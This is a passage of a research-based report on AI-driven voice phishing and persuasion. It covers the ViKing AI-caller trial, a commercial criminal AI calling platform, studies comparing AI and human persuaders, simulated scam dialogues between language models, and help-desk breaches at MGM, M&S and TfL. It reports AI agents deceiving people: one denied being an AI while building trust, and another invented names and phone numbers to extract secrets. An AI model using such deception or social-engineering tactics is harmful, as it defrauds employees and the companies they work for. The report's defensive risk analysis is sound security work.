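|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play a secretary and be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| 2 | Also: secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| 3 | Also: examples of such information, including direct phone numbers and passwords | 23 of 60 | 38% |
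| 4 | A new video stressing caution and saying that phone callers had already attacked the company | 20 of 60 | 33% |

Overall, 124 participants, or 52%, disclosed the information the bot was meant to obtain. Warnings cut the rate by more than half, and most of the drop came with the general rule and the examples. Groups 3 and 4 differ by only three people, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the news of past attacks may have added nothing. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, so differences between the four batches of volunteers could explain part of the trend.

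The researchers' breakdown of the failed calls implies that 49 of 80 people gave away the chief executive's number, 40 of 80 the social security number and 35 of 80 the login details. The bot's trouble with spelled-out passwords probably lowered the last figure. The strongest warnings also made some participants in the later groups refuse to give callers even public financial information.

Of the 116 people who did not disclose the secret, 48 offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email instead of flatly refusing. The bot then hung up. A more persistent caller might accept the transfer and try again, so the colleague needs the same rule.

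Questions also exposed the bot. When a participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the model invented a name and a history of meetings, and the participant ended the call. When another participant wanted to verify the request, it made up a phone number. These answers sounded fluent, so such questions help only if the employee knows the right answer or takes the time to check. The model also made more obvious mistakes, once introducing itself by the name of the person it was calling and a few times reading out an unfilled placeholder instead of a name.

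An attack call cost about 39 cents, most of it for the synthetic voice. At the measured success rates, each success cost about 50 cents against people with no warning and $1.16 against those with the strongest warning. Warnings help mainly by reducing the number of people who give away their company login. Figueiredo and Carvalho suggest that the higher cost per success could also deter attackers, but a working login is worth far more than a dollar to a criminal.

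The researchers acknowledge that the trial has limits. A paid volunteer playing a secretary has no job to lose and no real secret to protect, and may feel that the task is to be helpful. The trial also had no human callers for comparison, because the researchers could not spare people to make hundreds of calls. The disclosure rates therefore don't show whether ViKing did better or worse than a person would have.

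ViKing ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model several generations behind current ones. A year later DirectDefense, also using commercial services, reported replies in well under half ViKing's typical time. Some newer models take in and produce speech directly, without converting it to text and back. Voice cloning has also become faster. CovertSwarm reports that a researcher used free tools to clone a voice in under thirty seconds, then fooled a help desk with it on a live call. These improvements would raise ViKing's disclosure rates, but employees facing real consequences at work would probably disclose less. The effect of the warnings is more likely to have lasted, since it depends on the employee rather than the quality of the bot.

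### Whether people can tell, and whether it helps

After the calls, the researchers told participants that the callers had been AI. When asked later, 82% (about 197 of 240) said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Since 124 people gave away a secret, at least 81 must have both given one away and said they recognised the machine early. Some may have believed this only in hindsight, and others may have noticed only during a harmless call after the malicious one. The overlap still fits what Wintermeyer saw when human callers pretended to be bots. Employees can know or suspect that they are talking to a machine and still answer its questions.

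Listeners do badly at telling AI callers from human ones when the voice is the only clue. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested 22 people in the United States on 16 recordings of scam calls. Eight recordings used AI voices. For the other eight, two American men read the same four scripts, each script once calmly and once urgently. Listeners could answer "AI", "human" or "unsure", and 37.5% of their 352 answers were correct.

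The researchers describe the 37.5% score as worse than random guessing, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who said "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would get the same score on average. The safer conclusion is that the listeners could not tell the voices apart. A separate measure of their ability to do so was close to zero, which supports this.

The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI recordings and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Listeners treated hesitations, breathing and emotion as signs of a person, but the researchers had scripted every "uh" and "um" for both kinds of voice. People reading from a script can also sound stiff, which may explain why listeners mistook so many of them for AI. Nearly half the listeners were "very confident" in at least five of their answers. The nine listeners who had taken part in security awareness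 programmes got only about 40% right.

A recording is a poor substitute for a call, though. These clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and listeners could not ask a question or notice a long pause before the answer. ViKing's participants most often mentioned the voice as the sign that the caller was an AI, but many also complained about delays and interruptions, which a recording leaves out. But an employee on a real call is busy and is not listening for a machine. The sample was small, and the AI voices were stock American male voices, so the study cannot show how well people recognise a clone of someone they know. It still gives companies a good reason not to rely on employees to detect AI callers by ear.

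### Criminal use

By spring 2026, criminals could buy a ready-made AI caller. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform sold on cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. At ViKing's 39 cents a call, $4,000 would pay for about 10,000 calls, so buyers presumably pay for the convenience of having the whole attack in one place.

An attack through ATHR starts with an email that looks like a security alert and contains a phone number. The email has no malicious link or attachment, so a filter has little to detect. When the target calls the number, either a human operator or an AI agent answers. The agent follows a ten-section script in which it describes suspicious activity, leads the target through a fake account recovery and asks for a six-digit verification code. Meanwhile, fake login pages capture the target's password, and an operator can move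 the target from one page to the next during the call. The pages imitate Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, AOL and four cryptocurrency exchanges.

Some of the weaknesses seen at DEF CON matter less here because the target makes the call. A person who rings a large company's support line expects a scripted conversation and perhaps an automated voice. A fixed script also gives the model fewer chances to invent something. Calling back is a good defence against a stranger on the line, but here it works only if the employee gets the number from a source other than the email.

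Abnormal AI's picture of the ATHR dashboard showed 243 total interactions and 12 active sessions. This is evidence that somebody was running the platform, but the company does not say how many of the interactions were calls, how many of those the AI agent handled, or whether any were demonstrations for buyers. It names no victim and reports no losses. The company sells email security and recommends the kind of software it makes as the best defence. Most of the brands ATHR imitates suggest that it is aimed at individuals' money and personal accounts, although many employees use Google and Microsoft accounts at work. ATHR also has a full workspace for human operators, so its makers apparently don't expect the AI agent to handle every call.

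## AI and human persuaders compared

The ViKing trial had no human callers, so it could not show whether an AI is better than a person at the conversation itself. Testing that requires an experiment in which both attempt the same task, and for some years such experiments produced no clear winner. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined their results and found no consistent difference between language models and people, although the results varied a great deal between studies.

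Human callers used to be much more persuasive than AI callers on the telephone. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some late-paying borrowers to AI callers and others to human ones. In the first call each borrower answered, AI callers got a promise to pay 21 percentage points less often than human callers did. Borrowers were also more likely to break a promise if they had made it to an AI. The calls date from around 2021, before today's language models, so they are a poor guide to current systems. They are still useful because, unlike in most later experiments, the callers wanted people to do something that cost them money.

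### A week of messages from two strangers

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. The researchers recruited volunteers from one university's community and affiliated networks. Of the 32 who began the main study, 10 withdrew, leaving 22 people from 12 countries.

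The researchers told these volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent, but the volunteers learned this only afterwards. The agent ran on two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It wrote short, informal messages, waited before replying, and denied being an AI if asked. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, without the romance, and moved from small talk to more personal subjects over the week.

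At the end, the volunteers answered questions about how reliable each partner seemed, how freely they could confide in that partner and how connected they felt. The AI's average trust score was higher, by a margin that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). Its lead was clearest on emotional trust and connection. On reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.076).

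On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% of the 22 volunteers (about 10 people), and the human persuaded 18% (about 4). The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

Since every volunteer received both requests, the strength of the result depends on how many granted only one. If the four who granted the human's request also granted the AI's, six people granted only the AI's and none granted only the human's, a split that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody granted both, the split was ten to four, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The published results do not include how many people granted both, so the evidence that the AI won more trust is stronger than the evidence that it won more compliance.

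The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. They gave different stories, and the AI had brought up its app two days earlier. All the partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had good reason to think either app was safe.

The most likely explanation for the AI's lead is that it was more attentive. The volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one described it as a very good listener. Constant attention should help in a fraud that takes weeks of chatting, but it should matter less in a call to a help desk, because the call lasts a few minutes and a human caller can concentrate for that long.

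Criminals seem to divide the work in a similar way. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewees asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. But the operations left the last stage, in which the victim pays, to senior human staff, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

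### Debaters, canvassers and a pound for charity

In a much larger comparison, AI was clearly more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning that they published their plans before collecting data.

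In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so that the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

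The human opponents had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policy positions that everyone would argue.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
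| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1, although the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, nobody's reliably exceeded the AI's average.

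The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. In *Import AI 462*, Clark quoted the 10.8 pence lead reported in the paper's earlier version.

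The average depends on both how many people gave and how much each donor gave. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and its donors gave about 13 pence more each. Staff asked to reset a password either agree or refuse, so the 6-point difference is the closer comparison for an attack on staff.

Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy chats. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading does little to protect a company, because an attacker needs the employee's agreement for only a few minutes.

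### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that these differences explained the AI's lead, so they also tested a version limited to the debaters' typical message length and writing speed.

The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points without the constraint, but the difference fell to 0.0 with it (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's). Chats with the constrained AI ran to as many turns as those with the unconstrained AI, so participants did not get bored and leave. They rated the constrained AI's arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned less, but found it more human.

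The researchers' explanation is that people respond to the number of factual claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across all groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. Yet the debaters were as persuasive as the constrained AI, which made 12. They may have chosen their facts better, or been good at something that a count of facts doesn't measure. The constraint also changed message length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

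The constrained AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, who had spent about 16 paid hours preparing and been coached on how to beat it. Ordinary people moved opinions only about half as far as those debaters did. An attacker who replaces an average human caller with an AI of this quality might therefore still gain a good deal, even if the AI is limited to human speed.

### What this may mean for phone calls

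Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, so any conclusion about phone calls is an inference. Nobody can speak 294 words in a second. An AI caller has to speak at a pace the listener can follow and stop when the listener talks.

By rough arithmetic, an AI could lose much of its advantage in word count when it persuades by phone instead of text. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people talked aloud with an AI, and the average conversation contained about 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or 126 words a minute for both speakers together. The unconstrained AI in the text experiments wrote around 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute chat. A phone call of that length would have room for about the same number of words in total, and the AI would have to share them with the employee. A human persuader would gain from the switch to voice, because the debaters typed only about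 34 words a minute and people speak much faster than that.

An AI therefore produces words more slowly in speech than in text, while a person produces them faster. If the AI's lead comes mainly from the volume of what it writes, most of that lead should disappear on the phone. Some of it might remain, since a model can still recall facts without pausing. The AI could also do worse than the person, because AI callers have problems with silences and interruptions that don't arise in a text chat with strict turns.

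A spoken AI can still be persuasive. In the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, 616 people in the UK either talked with GPT-4o about feminism or, as a control, recorded their own views. The model was instructed to keep to a position and give short replies, but was not instructed to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 10, it moved people's opinions by almost one point when it held that feminism had not gone far enough, and by about 0.4 when it held the opposite. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also found that an AI changed opinions in audio, though with only 24 participants, who could read a transcript as they listened. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so they don't show whether an AI or a human would be more persuasive on the phone.

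An AI could flatter people as easily in speech as in writing. The model in *The AI's Poker Face* agreed with people or softened its disagreement in most conversations. People found these conversations more pleasant and persuasive, but they did not change their opinions any more than other people did. How persuasive a caller seems is therefore a poor measure of the caller's influence.

The AI's lead in text may transfer more easily to the chat programs that colleagues use at work, but an AI that answers every question within a second, in 300 polished words, doesn't seem like a colleague. To pass as one, it would have to write shorter and slower messages, and so give up the advantage that let it beat the debaters. The agent in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* wrote short, delayed messages and still won more trust, which suggests that patience over several days can partly make up for writing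 less.

### From opinions to workplace procedure

An employee who resets a password for a stranger usually breaks a rule, while a person who changes their mind about a policy or gives 30 pence to charity does not. The decision is also different. Participants in the policy experiments had to decide whether an argument was good, but a help-desk agent has to decide whether the caller really is the regional manager. Dozens of facts may help persuade someone about a policy, but they would sound strange from a caller who has only lost a phone.

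Another finding by Hackenburg and colleagues probably carries over better. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. If employees are no better at this, listening more carefully will not protect them, and they need to check claims outside the conversation.

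Workplace stakes could change the results in either direction. An employee with a job to lose may be more careful than a volunteer with a £1 bonus at stake. But many employees are paid to help, and a help-desk agent who resets passwords all day may need very little persuading. IBM's testers report never having failed against the help desks they call, so an AI could not succeed more often there. It only needs to be about as persuasive as a person to be useful to an attacker, who can then run many calls at once.

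The persuaders in the policy and donation experiments were also strangers to the listeners, and the researchers warn that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. An impostor tries to exploit that kind of trust. The request for an app at the end of the week-long study is closer to an attack, since the partner had built trust before asking. But the partner was openly a new acquaintance, and the volunteers had no rule requiring them to refuse.

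Research on AI-written phishing has a similar gap. The review *SoK* (2025) finds that user studies often only ask participants to judge whether a message is credible or whether an AI wrote it. Those judgments don't show whether participants would have done what the attacker wanted. Heiding and colleagues' survey on scam calls has the same weakness.

A willing organisation could settle much of this by having trained people and an AI make the same request to randomly chosen employees, and counting how often each got an employee to break the procedure. None of these studies did that. For now, the safest reading is that AI can match skilled people at conversation and beats them in fast written argument, but its success rate against staff who have a rule to follow is unknown.

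### When an AI plays the victim

Trials with real employees are slow and can upset people, so researchers also have one language model try to deceive another. This lets them run thousands of conversations and record every step. Yuan and colleagues produced 18,648 dialogues this way, enough to calculate how often each kind of defence followed each kind of attack. They found, for instance, that attackers relied on urgency more in English than in Chinese and that defenders in the two languages reacted differently to the same tactic, which a small trial with people could not have shown.

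In *VishBox v2*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used text conversations to simulate phone scammers who pose as South Korean police or prosecutors. One model planned and wrote the attacker's lines, and another played the victim. Attackers who hurried from one stage of the story to the next succeeded in 4.4% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who filled in each stage. Sudden demands to install an app also tended to make the simulated victim suspicious. If people react the same way, staff training that focuses on pushy callers may prepare employees poorly for patient ones.

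The simulated scammers in *VishBox v2* succeeded in 223 of 571 attempts (39%), while Yuan and colleagues found a success rate of 4% to 5%. Neither figure is an estimate for people, and the difference comes at least partly from the researchers' choices. Yuan and colleagues used a single victim, a generic ordinary user. Depending on the language, 30% to 41% of their dialogues had no clear result by the ten-turn limit, so a longer limit might have produced more successes or more detections.

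*VishBox v2* used a model to play the victims, who had written personalities. An anxious, careless character went along with the caller in 90.9% of its replies, while a calm, conscientious one did so in 4.7%. A different mix of characters would therefore have produced a different overall rate. A company could not work out its own risk from such numbers unless it knew how many of its employees resemble each character and how closely the model's behaviour resembles theirs.

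It is unclear whether a simulated victim responds at all like real staff. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), which also used a model as the victim of phishing, notes that researchers disagree about how well language models predict human responses. A simulated victim has no queue of waiting callers and no colleague at the next desk to ask. Its training data may also include a great deal about scams, which could make it more suspicious than a busy employee.

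The simulated attackers are imperfect too. Three police officers rated the conversations in *VishBox v2* 4.11 out of 5 for realism, but found the threats milder than in real cases. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), older adults practised against an AI playing a scammer. Some found it mechanical, and one expected a real scammer to be more persistent and therefore more exhausting. Simulations like these are a cheap way to choose which tactics and defences to test with people, but those tests are still needed to measure success rates.

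## Help-desk calls and what they cost

The experiments with volunteers end when somebody agrees to a request, so they don't measure what that agreement can cost an organisation. The best evidence comes from a few real intrusions whose victims later had to account for their losses to investors, members of parliament or a court.

### MGM Resorts, 2023

A month after the September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, a casino and hotel company, its chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, told an industry conference that it had one call centre for everyday computer faults and another for technical staff. The attackers had deceived the second, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Corporate terrorism at its finest’* (2023). Technical staff tend to have wide permissions, so a reset at that desk gives an attacker more access.

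Okta, which supplied MGM's login system, had warned customers in August that callers were persuading service desks to reset the multi-factor authentication of highly privileged users. The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023), a Bloomberg report, also quotes a former MGM employee as saying that staff could get a password reset by giving their name, employee number and date of birth. MGM declined to comment on the claim. If it is true, the agent who took the call may have followed the procedure.

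MGM has published little about how the intrusion spread. Tenable's *The MGM Breach and the Role of IdP in Modern Cyber Attacks* reports that the attackers claimed to have encrypted more than 100 servers, which neither MGM nor the authorities have confirmed. Hornbuckle said that MGM noticed the intruders by the second day and began shutting down its own systems to protect data, and that the criminals then shut down the rest. The company had 36,000 hotel rooms to run and no working telephones, casino system, hotel system or room keys for four or five days. The disruption lasted nine days. MGM paid no ransom, partly because Hornbuckle expected recovery to take just as long with the attackers' decryption keys.

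MGM Resorts (2023) estimated in a filing to the US securities regulator that the attack would reduce its operating earnings before rent by about $100 million. According to S&P Global (2023), that was roughly 10% of what the company's American properties had earned in the same quarter a year earlier. MGM also spent just under $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers, so nearly all the loss came from lost business. Occupancy in September was 88%, down from 93% a year before. CoStar reports that quarterly revenue at the Las Vegas properties fell by $195 million, although July and August had been level with 2022.

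The $100 million does not measure the effect on customers. The attackers took their names, birth dates and driving licence numbers, and in a limited number of cases their social security or passport numbers. The US Federal Trade Commission then issued a formal demand for information, and MGM Resorts (2024) petitioned the agency to withdraw or narrow it.

Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, suffered a similar attack at about the same time, through an outside IT support firm, but its casinos stayed open. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Caesars paid the attackers tens of millions of dollars, and the company admitted that it could not guarantee they had deleted the stolen data. Much the same deception led to quite different losses at the two companies. MGM lost the use of its systems, while Caesars faced a threat to publish data, so comparing them can't establish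 whether paying is cheaper.

### Marks and Spencer, 2025

In July 2025, Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S), gave MPs a fuller account of the attack on his company, recorded in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on 17 April by impersonating a particular person whose details they had, and the deception involved a third party. M&S noticed the attack on 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend, and held its first crisis meeting at ten that night. The attackers first contacted the company about a week after they got in.

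M&S has not said publicly who took the call. Its chief executive, Stuart Machin, attributed the breach to human error and said the attackers had deceived a contractor's employees, according to Tech Monitor. The Independent relays a report from unnamed sources that attackers at the Co-op, another British retailer, had an employee's password reset, and that M&S's attackers used a similar tactic. M&S later ended its service-desk contract with the Indian company TCS, but TCS called the contract's end and the breach "clearly unrelated". TechRadar's *M&S drops TCS IT service desk contract* notes that nobody has confirmed where the attackers got in.

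How the intrusion spread is also uncertain. Slides from an accountants' webinar, ICAEW's *M&S & Coop Cyber Incidents 2025*, say that a privileged user's password was reset, and that the attackers then copied the company's store of passwords and used it to reach other servers. M&S has not confirmed this, but Norman told MPs that the company's mix of old and new systems made it harder to divide into compartments. More than half the systems were unaffected, and M&S took many of the others offline as a defence.

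That defence was expensive. M&S stopped selling online for six weeks, according to Food Manufacture's *M&S profits hit hard* (2025). RTÉ reports that online clothing orders stopped for nearly two months and that customers could not collect online orders from shops for nearly four months. Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance, and said each week without online trading cost about £10 million. Six weeks at that rate come to about £60 million, a fifth of the total. Much of the rest came from shops that stayed open. Food went to waste, staff managed stock by hand, and M&S marked down unsold seasonal clothes.

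Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) suggest that Norman's estimate of £300 million is reasonable for lost trade but too low for the full cost. Adjusted profit before tax fell by about £210 million, from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The later figure includes £100 million from insurers, without which the drop would have been about £310 million. It also leaves out £131.3 million of costs directly related to the attack, £109.3 million of which went on restoring systems. Adding those costs gives about £440 million before insurance. Higher wages and taxes caused some of the drop, but food sales also grew by 7%, which would have raised profit in a normal year.

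### Who made the calls

As far as the public knows, humans carried out these attacks. Okta's security chief said that "all signs" in the MGM case pointed to Scattered Spider, a loose group of young English speakers known for impersonating employees to help desks. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on M&S, the Co-op and Harrods (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group*).

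A third case provides the clearest evidence. In 2024 two teenagers and others unknown broke into the systems of Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport operator. LBC's *TfL cyber-criminals behind 'Britain's biggest transport hack' jailed for 11 years* reports that the court heard they tricked the help desk into resetting a password, worked through the night for 16 hours and eventually reached the highest level of access. One of them filmed the intrusion and broadcast its progress to a small audience. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair* (2026), the judge found that they had acted mainly out of "selfish bravado". A US indictment, which no court has tested, accuses one of the two, with other members of the group, of 120 intrusions for which victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms, according to Krebs's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on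 Day 1 of Trial* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions AI in the calls, and Okta described the techniques it had warned about as low-tech. M&S gave the police the full details of how the attackers got in but has not published them, so AI could have been used there. The losses can be explained without AI, though, and the cases show what a persuasive call can lead to, whether a person or an AI makes it.

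AI could let more people make such calls. According to a report covered by SecurityBrief UK, the attackers' fluent English, with its local idioms and accents, is a "critical enabler" of their success with help desks. Criminals who lack that fluency could now use a language model and a synthetic voice instead.

### When the caller claims to be the help desk

The attackers at MGM and TfL rang the help desk. In the cases from the third quarter of 2026 mentioned earlier, which Cisco's security research group Talos handled, the attackers posed as the help desk and contacted employees by phone, email and Microsoft Teams. They needed only names, email addresses and a knowledge of how IT support conversations usually go to talk employees into starting remote-support sessions, which let an outsider control the employee's computer.

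One of these sessions ended in ransomware, Help Net Security reports. After the call, remote-management software already on the company's network installed the attackers' program. The attackers then disabled security tools and copied data out over several days. Talos rarely sees ransomware groups take so long, and the delay gave the company more time than usual to notice. In another case, the victim called the attackers through a fake support number in a browser pop-up.

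The people contacted varied in rank and role, so a company that gave extra protection only to executives and administrators would have left many of them exposed. An employee who is already logged in can also hand over a working session without revealing a password or approving a login prompt.

### How common such calls are

Published figures for voice phishing measure different things. Mandiant's figure of 11% for 2025 covers only investigations in which it could identify how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Verizon's annual breach report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, but its new figures on phone lures come from simulated attacks, according to a summary by Ucar, founder of the security company Keepnet.

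| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | Intrusions investigated in 2025 with a known way in | 11% began with voice phishing |
| CrowdStrike, in Dickinson Wright | Voice-phishing intrusions in the first half of 2026, against the previous six months | Doubled |
| Verizon 2026, in Ucar | Median click rate in simulated attacks | 2% for voice and text lures, 1.4% for email |
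| Gartner, in IT-Online | 297 security chiefs, asked in spring 2026 about the previous year | 41% had at least one incident with a deepfake in an audio call |
| Cisco Talos, in Help Net Security | Cases in the third quarter of 2026 with a known way in | 37% began with phishing |

These figures measure different things, so adding or averaging them would be meaningless. Mandiant's and Talos's percentages are shares of intrusions, Verizon's are shares of people who received a harmless test, and Gartner's is a share of organisations. CrowdStrike's is a growth rate, which could describe a rise from ten cases to twenty or from a thousand to two thousand. The same intrusion may also appear in more than one count. Verizon's 40% gap between phone and email lures is a relative difference, and it would look smaller if stated as 0.6 percentage points.

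Together, the figures suggest that voice phishing is a common way into companies and is probably growing. None of them measures how likely a given call is to succeed, because incident responders see the calls that worked, and calls that employees hang up on are rarely counted.

### From one call to an expected loss

A company that wants to estimate its own risk needs that missing chance, and then has to work out what repeated calls do to it. Call the chance that one call succeeds p. The call fails with probability 1 − p, and if the calls are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

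1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker calls 40 employees of the freight company imagined earlier, and each call has a 5% chance of success. The chance that all 40 calls fail is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has an 87% chance of getting in. If each call had a 2% chance of success, the attacker's chance of getting in would still be 55%. Norman made the same point to MPs when he said that an attacker facing 50,000 people with access to M&S's systems only had to be lucky once.

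However, real calls are not independent. If the tenth employee finds the call odd and reports it, the company can warn everyone else. Suppose the warning reduces the chance of success from 5% to 2% for each of the remaining 30 calls. Warnings reduced disclosure by about the same proportion in the ViKing trial, although participants there were warned before the calls began. The attacker's overall chance then falls from 87% to 67%. If the warning made every later call fail, it would fall to 40%. A human caller working through a list leaves the company time to send such a warning, but an automated system that places all 40 calls at once leaves almost none. This may be the most important practical difference that AI makes here.

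The outcomes of calls to a single help desk can be linked because all its agents follow the same procedure. Suppose a company can't tell whether its desk has a strict procedure that stops every caller or a lax one that lets 10% through, and thinks both equally likely. The average chance of success per call is 5%, but the chance that at least one of 40 calls succeeds is only about 49%, because there is a 50% chance that the procedure is strict and every call fails. The company would learn more from testing the procedure a few times than from calculating a precise average.

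Getting in is also only the first step. An intruder still has to reach systems that matter and avoid being stopped before doing damage. A rough estimate of the business impact multiplies these steps:

expected loss = chance of getting in × chance of then reaching critical systems × chance that defenders then fail to stop it × size of the loss

With invented chances of 87%, 20% and 50% for the three steps and an invented loss of £20 million, the freight company's expected loss from one such campaign is about £1.7 million. The company must estimate each later chance assuming the earlier step has happened. A red-team engagement can help because it can start from one compromised account and test the second and third steps directly.

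The formula also helps compare safeguards. If training halved the success rate of each call from 5% to 2.5%, the attacker's chance of getting in would fall only from 87% to 64%, because the attacker makes so many attempts. The expected loss would be about £1.3 million. If the company instead halved the chance of moving from an ordinary account to critical systems, the expected loss would halve to about £0.9 million. Hornbuckle and Norman both stressed this kind of separation between systems after the attacks on their companies.

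The size of the loss is the hardest part to estimate. Multiplying weekly online profit by the weeks offline would have produced only a fifth of M&S's own £300 million estimate. Estimates can also be far too high. Prosecutors in the TfL case suggested that the damage could have reached £56 billion if the intruders had closed the transport network. The judge called this highly speculative, because no closure happened or was intended, and put the repair work at about £25 million. TfL says it also lost £10 million in income. A tester who reaches the same level of access in a simulation should start from repair costs and lost income like these, and describe a network closure as a separate scenario with its own assumptions.

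An expected loss of £1.7 million can also mislead a board, because the freight company would lose either nothing or about £20 million. The board mainly needs to know whether the company could survive the larger loss. Norman said the attack would have been ruinous for M&S in its weaker years, when it had £2 billion of debt. A year before the attack, M&S had changed its insurance so that it bore smaller losses itself and was covered for a catastrophe. Other losses, such as data stolen from connected applications, may involve no shutdown and need a separate estimate.

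### Checks that don't depend on recognising a fake

Most of these intrusions worked because someone accepted a caller's claim about who they were. Personal details are poor proof of identity, but MGM's procedure reportedly relied on them, and the M&S attackers had them ready.

The simplest improvement is to call the person back on a number already on file, as the freight company's help desk could have done. Employees can do the same when "the help desk" contacts them. In one of the Talos cases, the employee could have hung up and called the company's own support line. Calling back doesn't work when the caller claims to have lost their phone, a very common pretext, because the help desk then has no known number to call. An attacker may also persuade someone to change the number on file first, so changing a number needs a check as strict as the one for a password reset.

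The company can also require a second approver, such as the employee's manager, who confirms the request from their own account. If the second approver accepted one in five of the false requests that got past the first, the chance of each call succeeding would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one success in 40 calls would fall from 87% to 33%. The benefit is smaller if both people rely on the same urgent story. The second approver has to contact the employee separately, which takes time, so companies may want to keep this check for accounts with wide permissions.

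Login methods that resist phishing, such as hardware keys, are worth having because attackers often target ordinary multi-factor authentication. Cisco Talos (2026) found abuse of login systems in 65% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35% in the first. Attackers stole tokens from open sessions, wore users down with repeated prompts, or registered their own devices. But a hardware key doesn't stop an employee from opening a remote-support session for a stranger, and attackers can get around it if the procedure for replacing it is weak.

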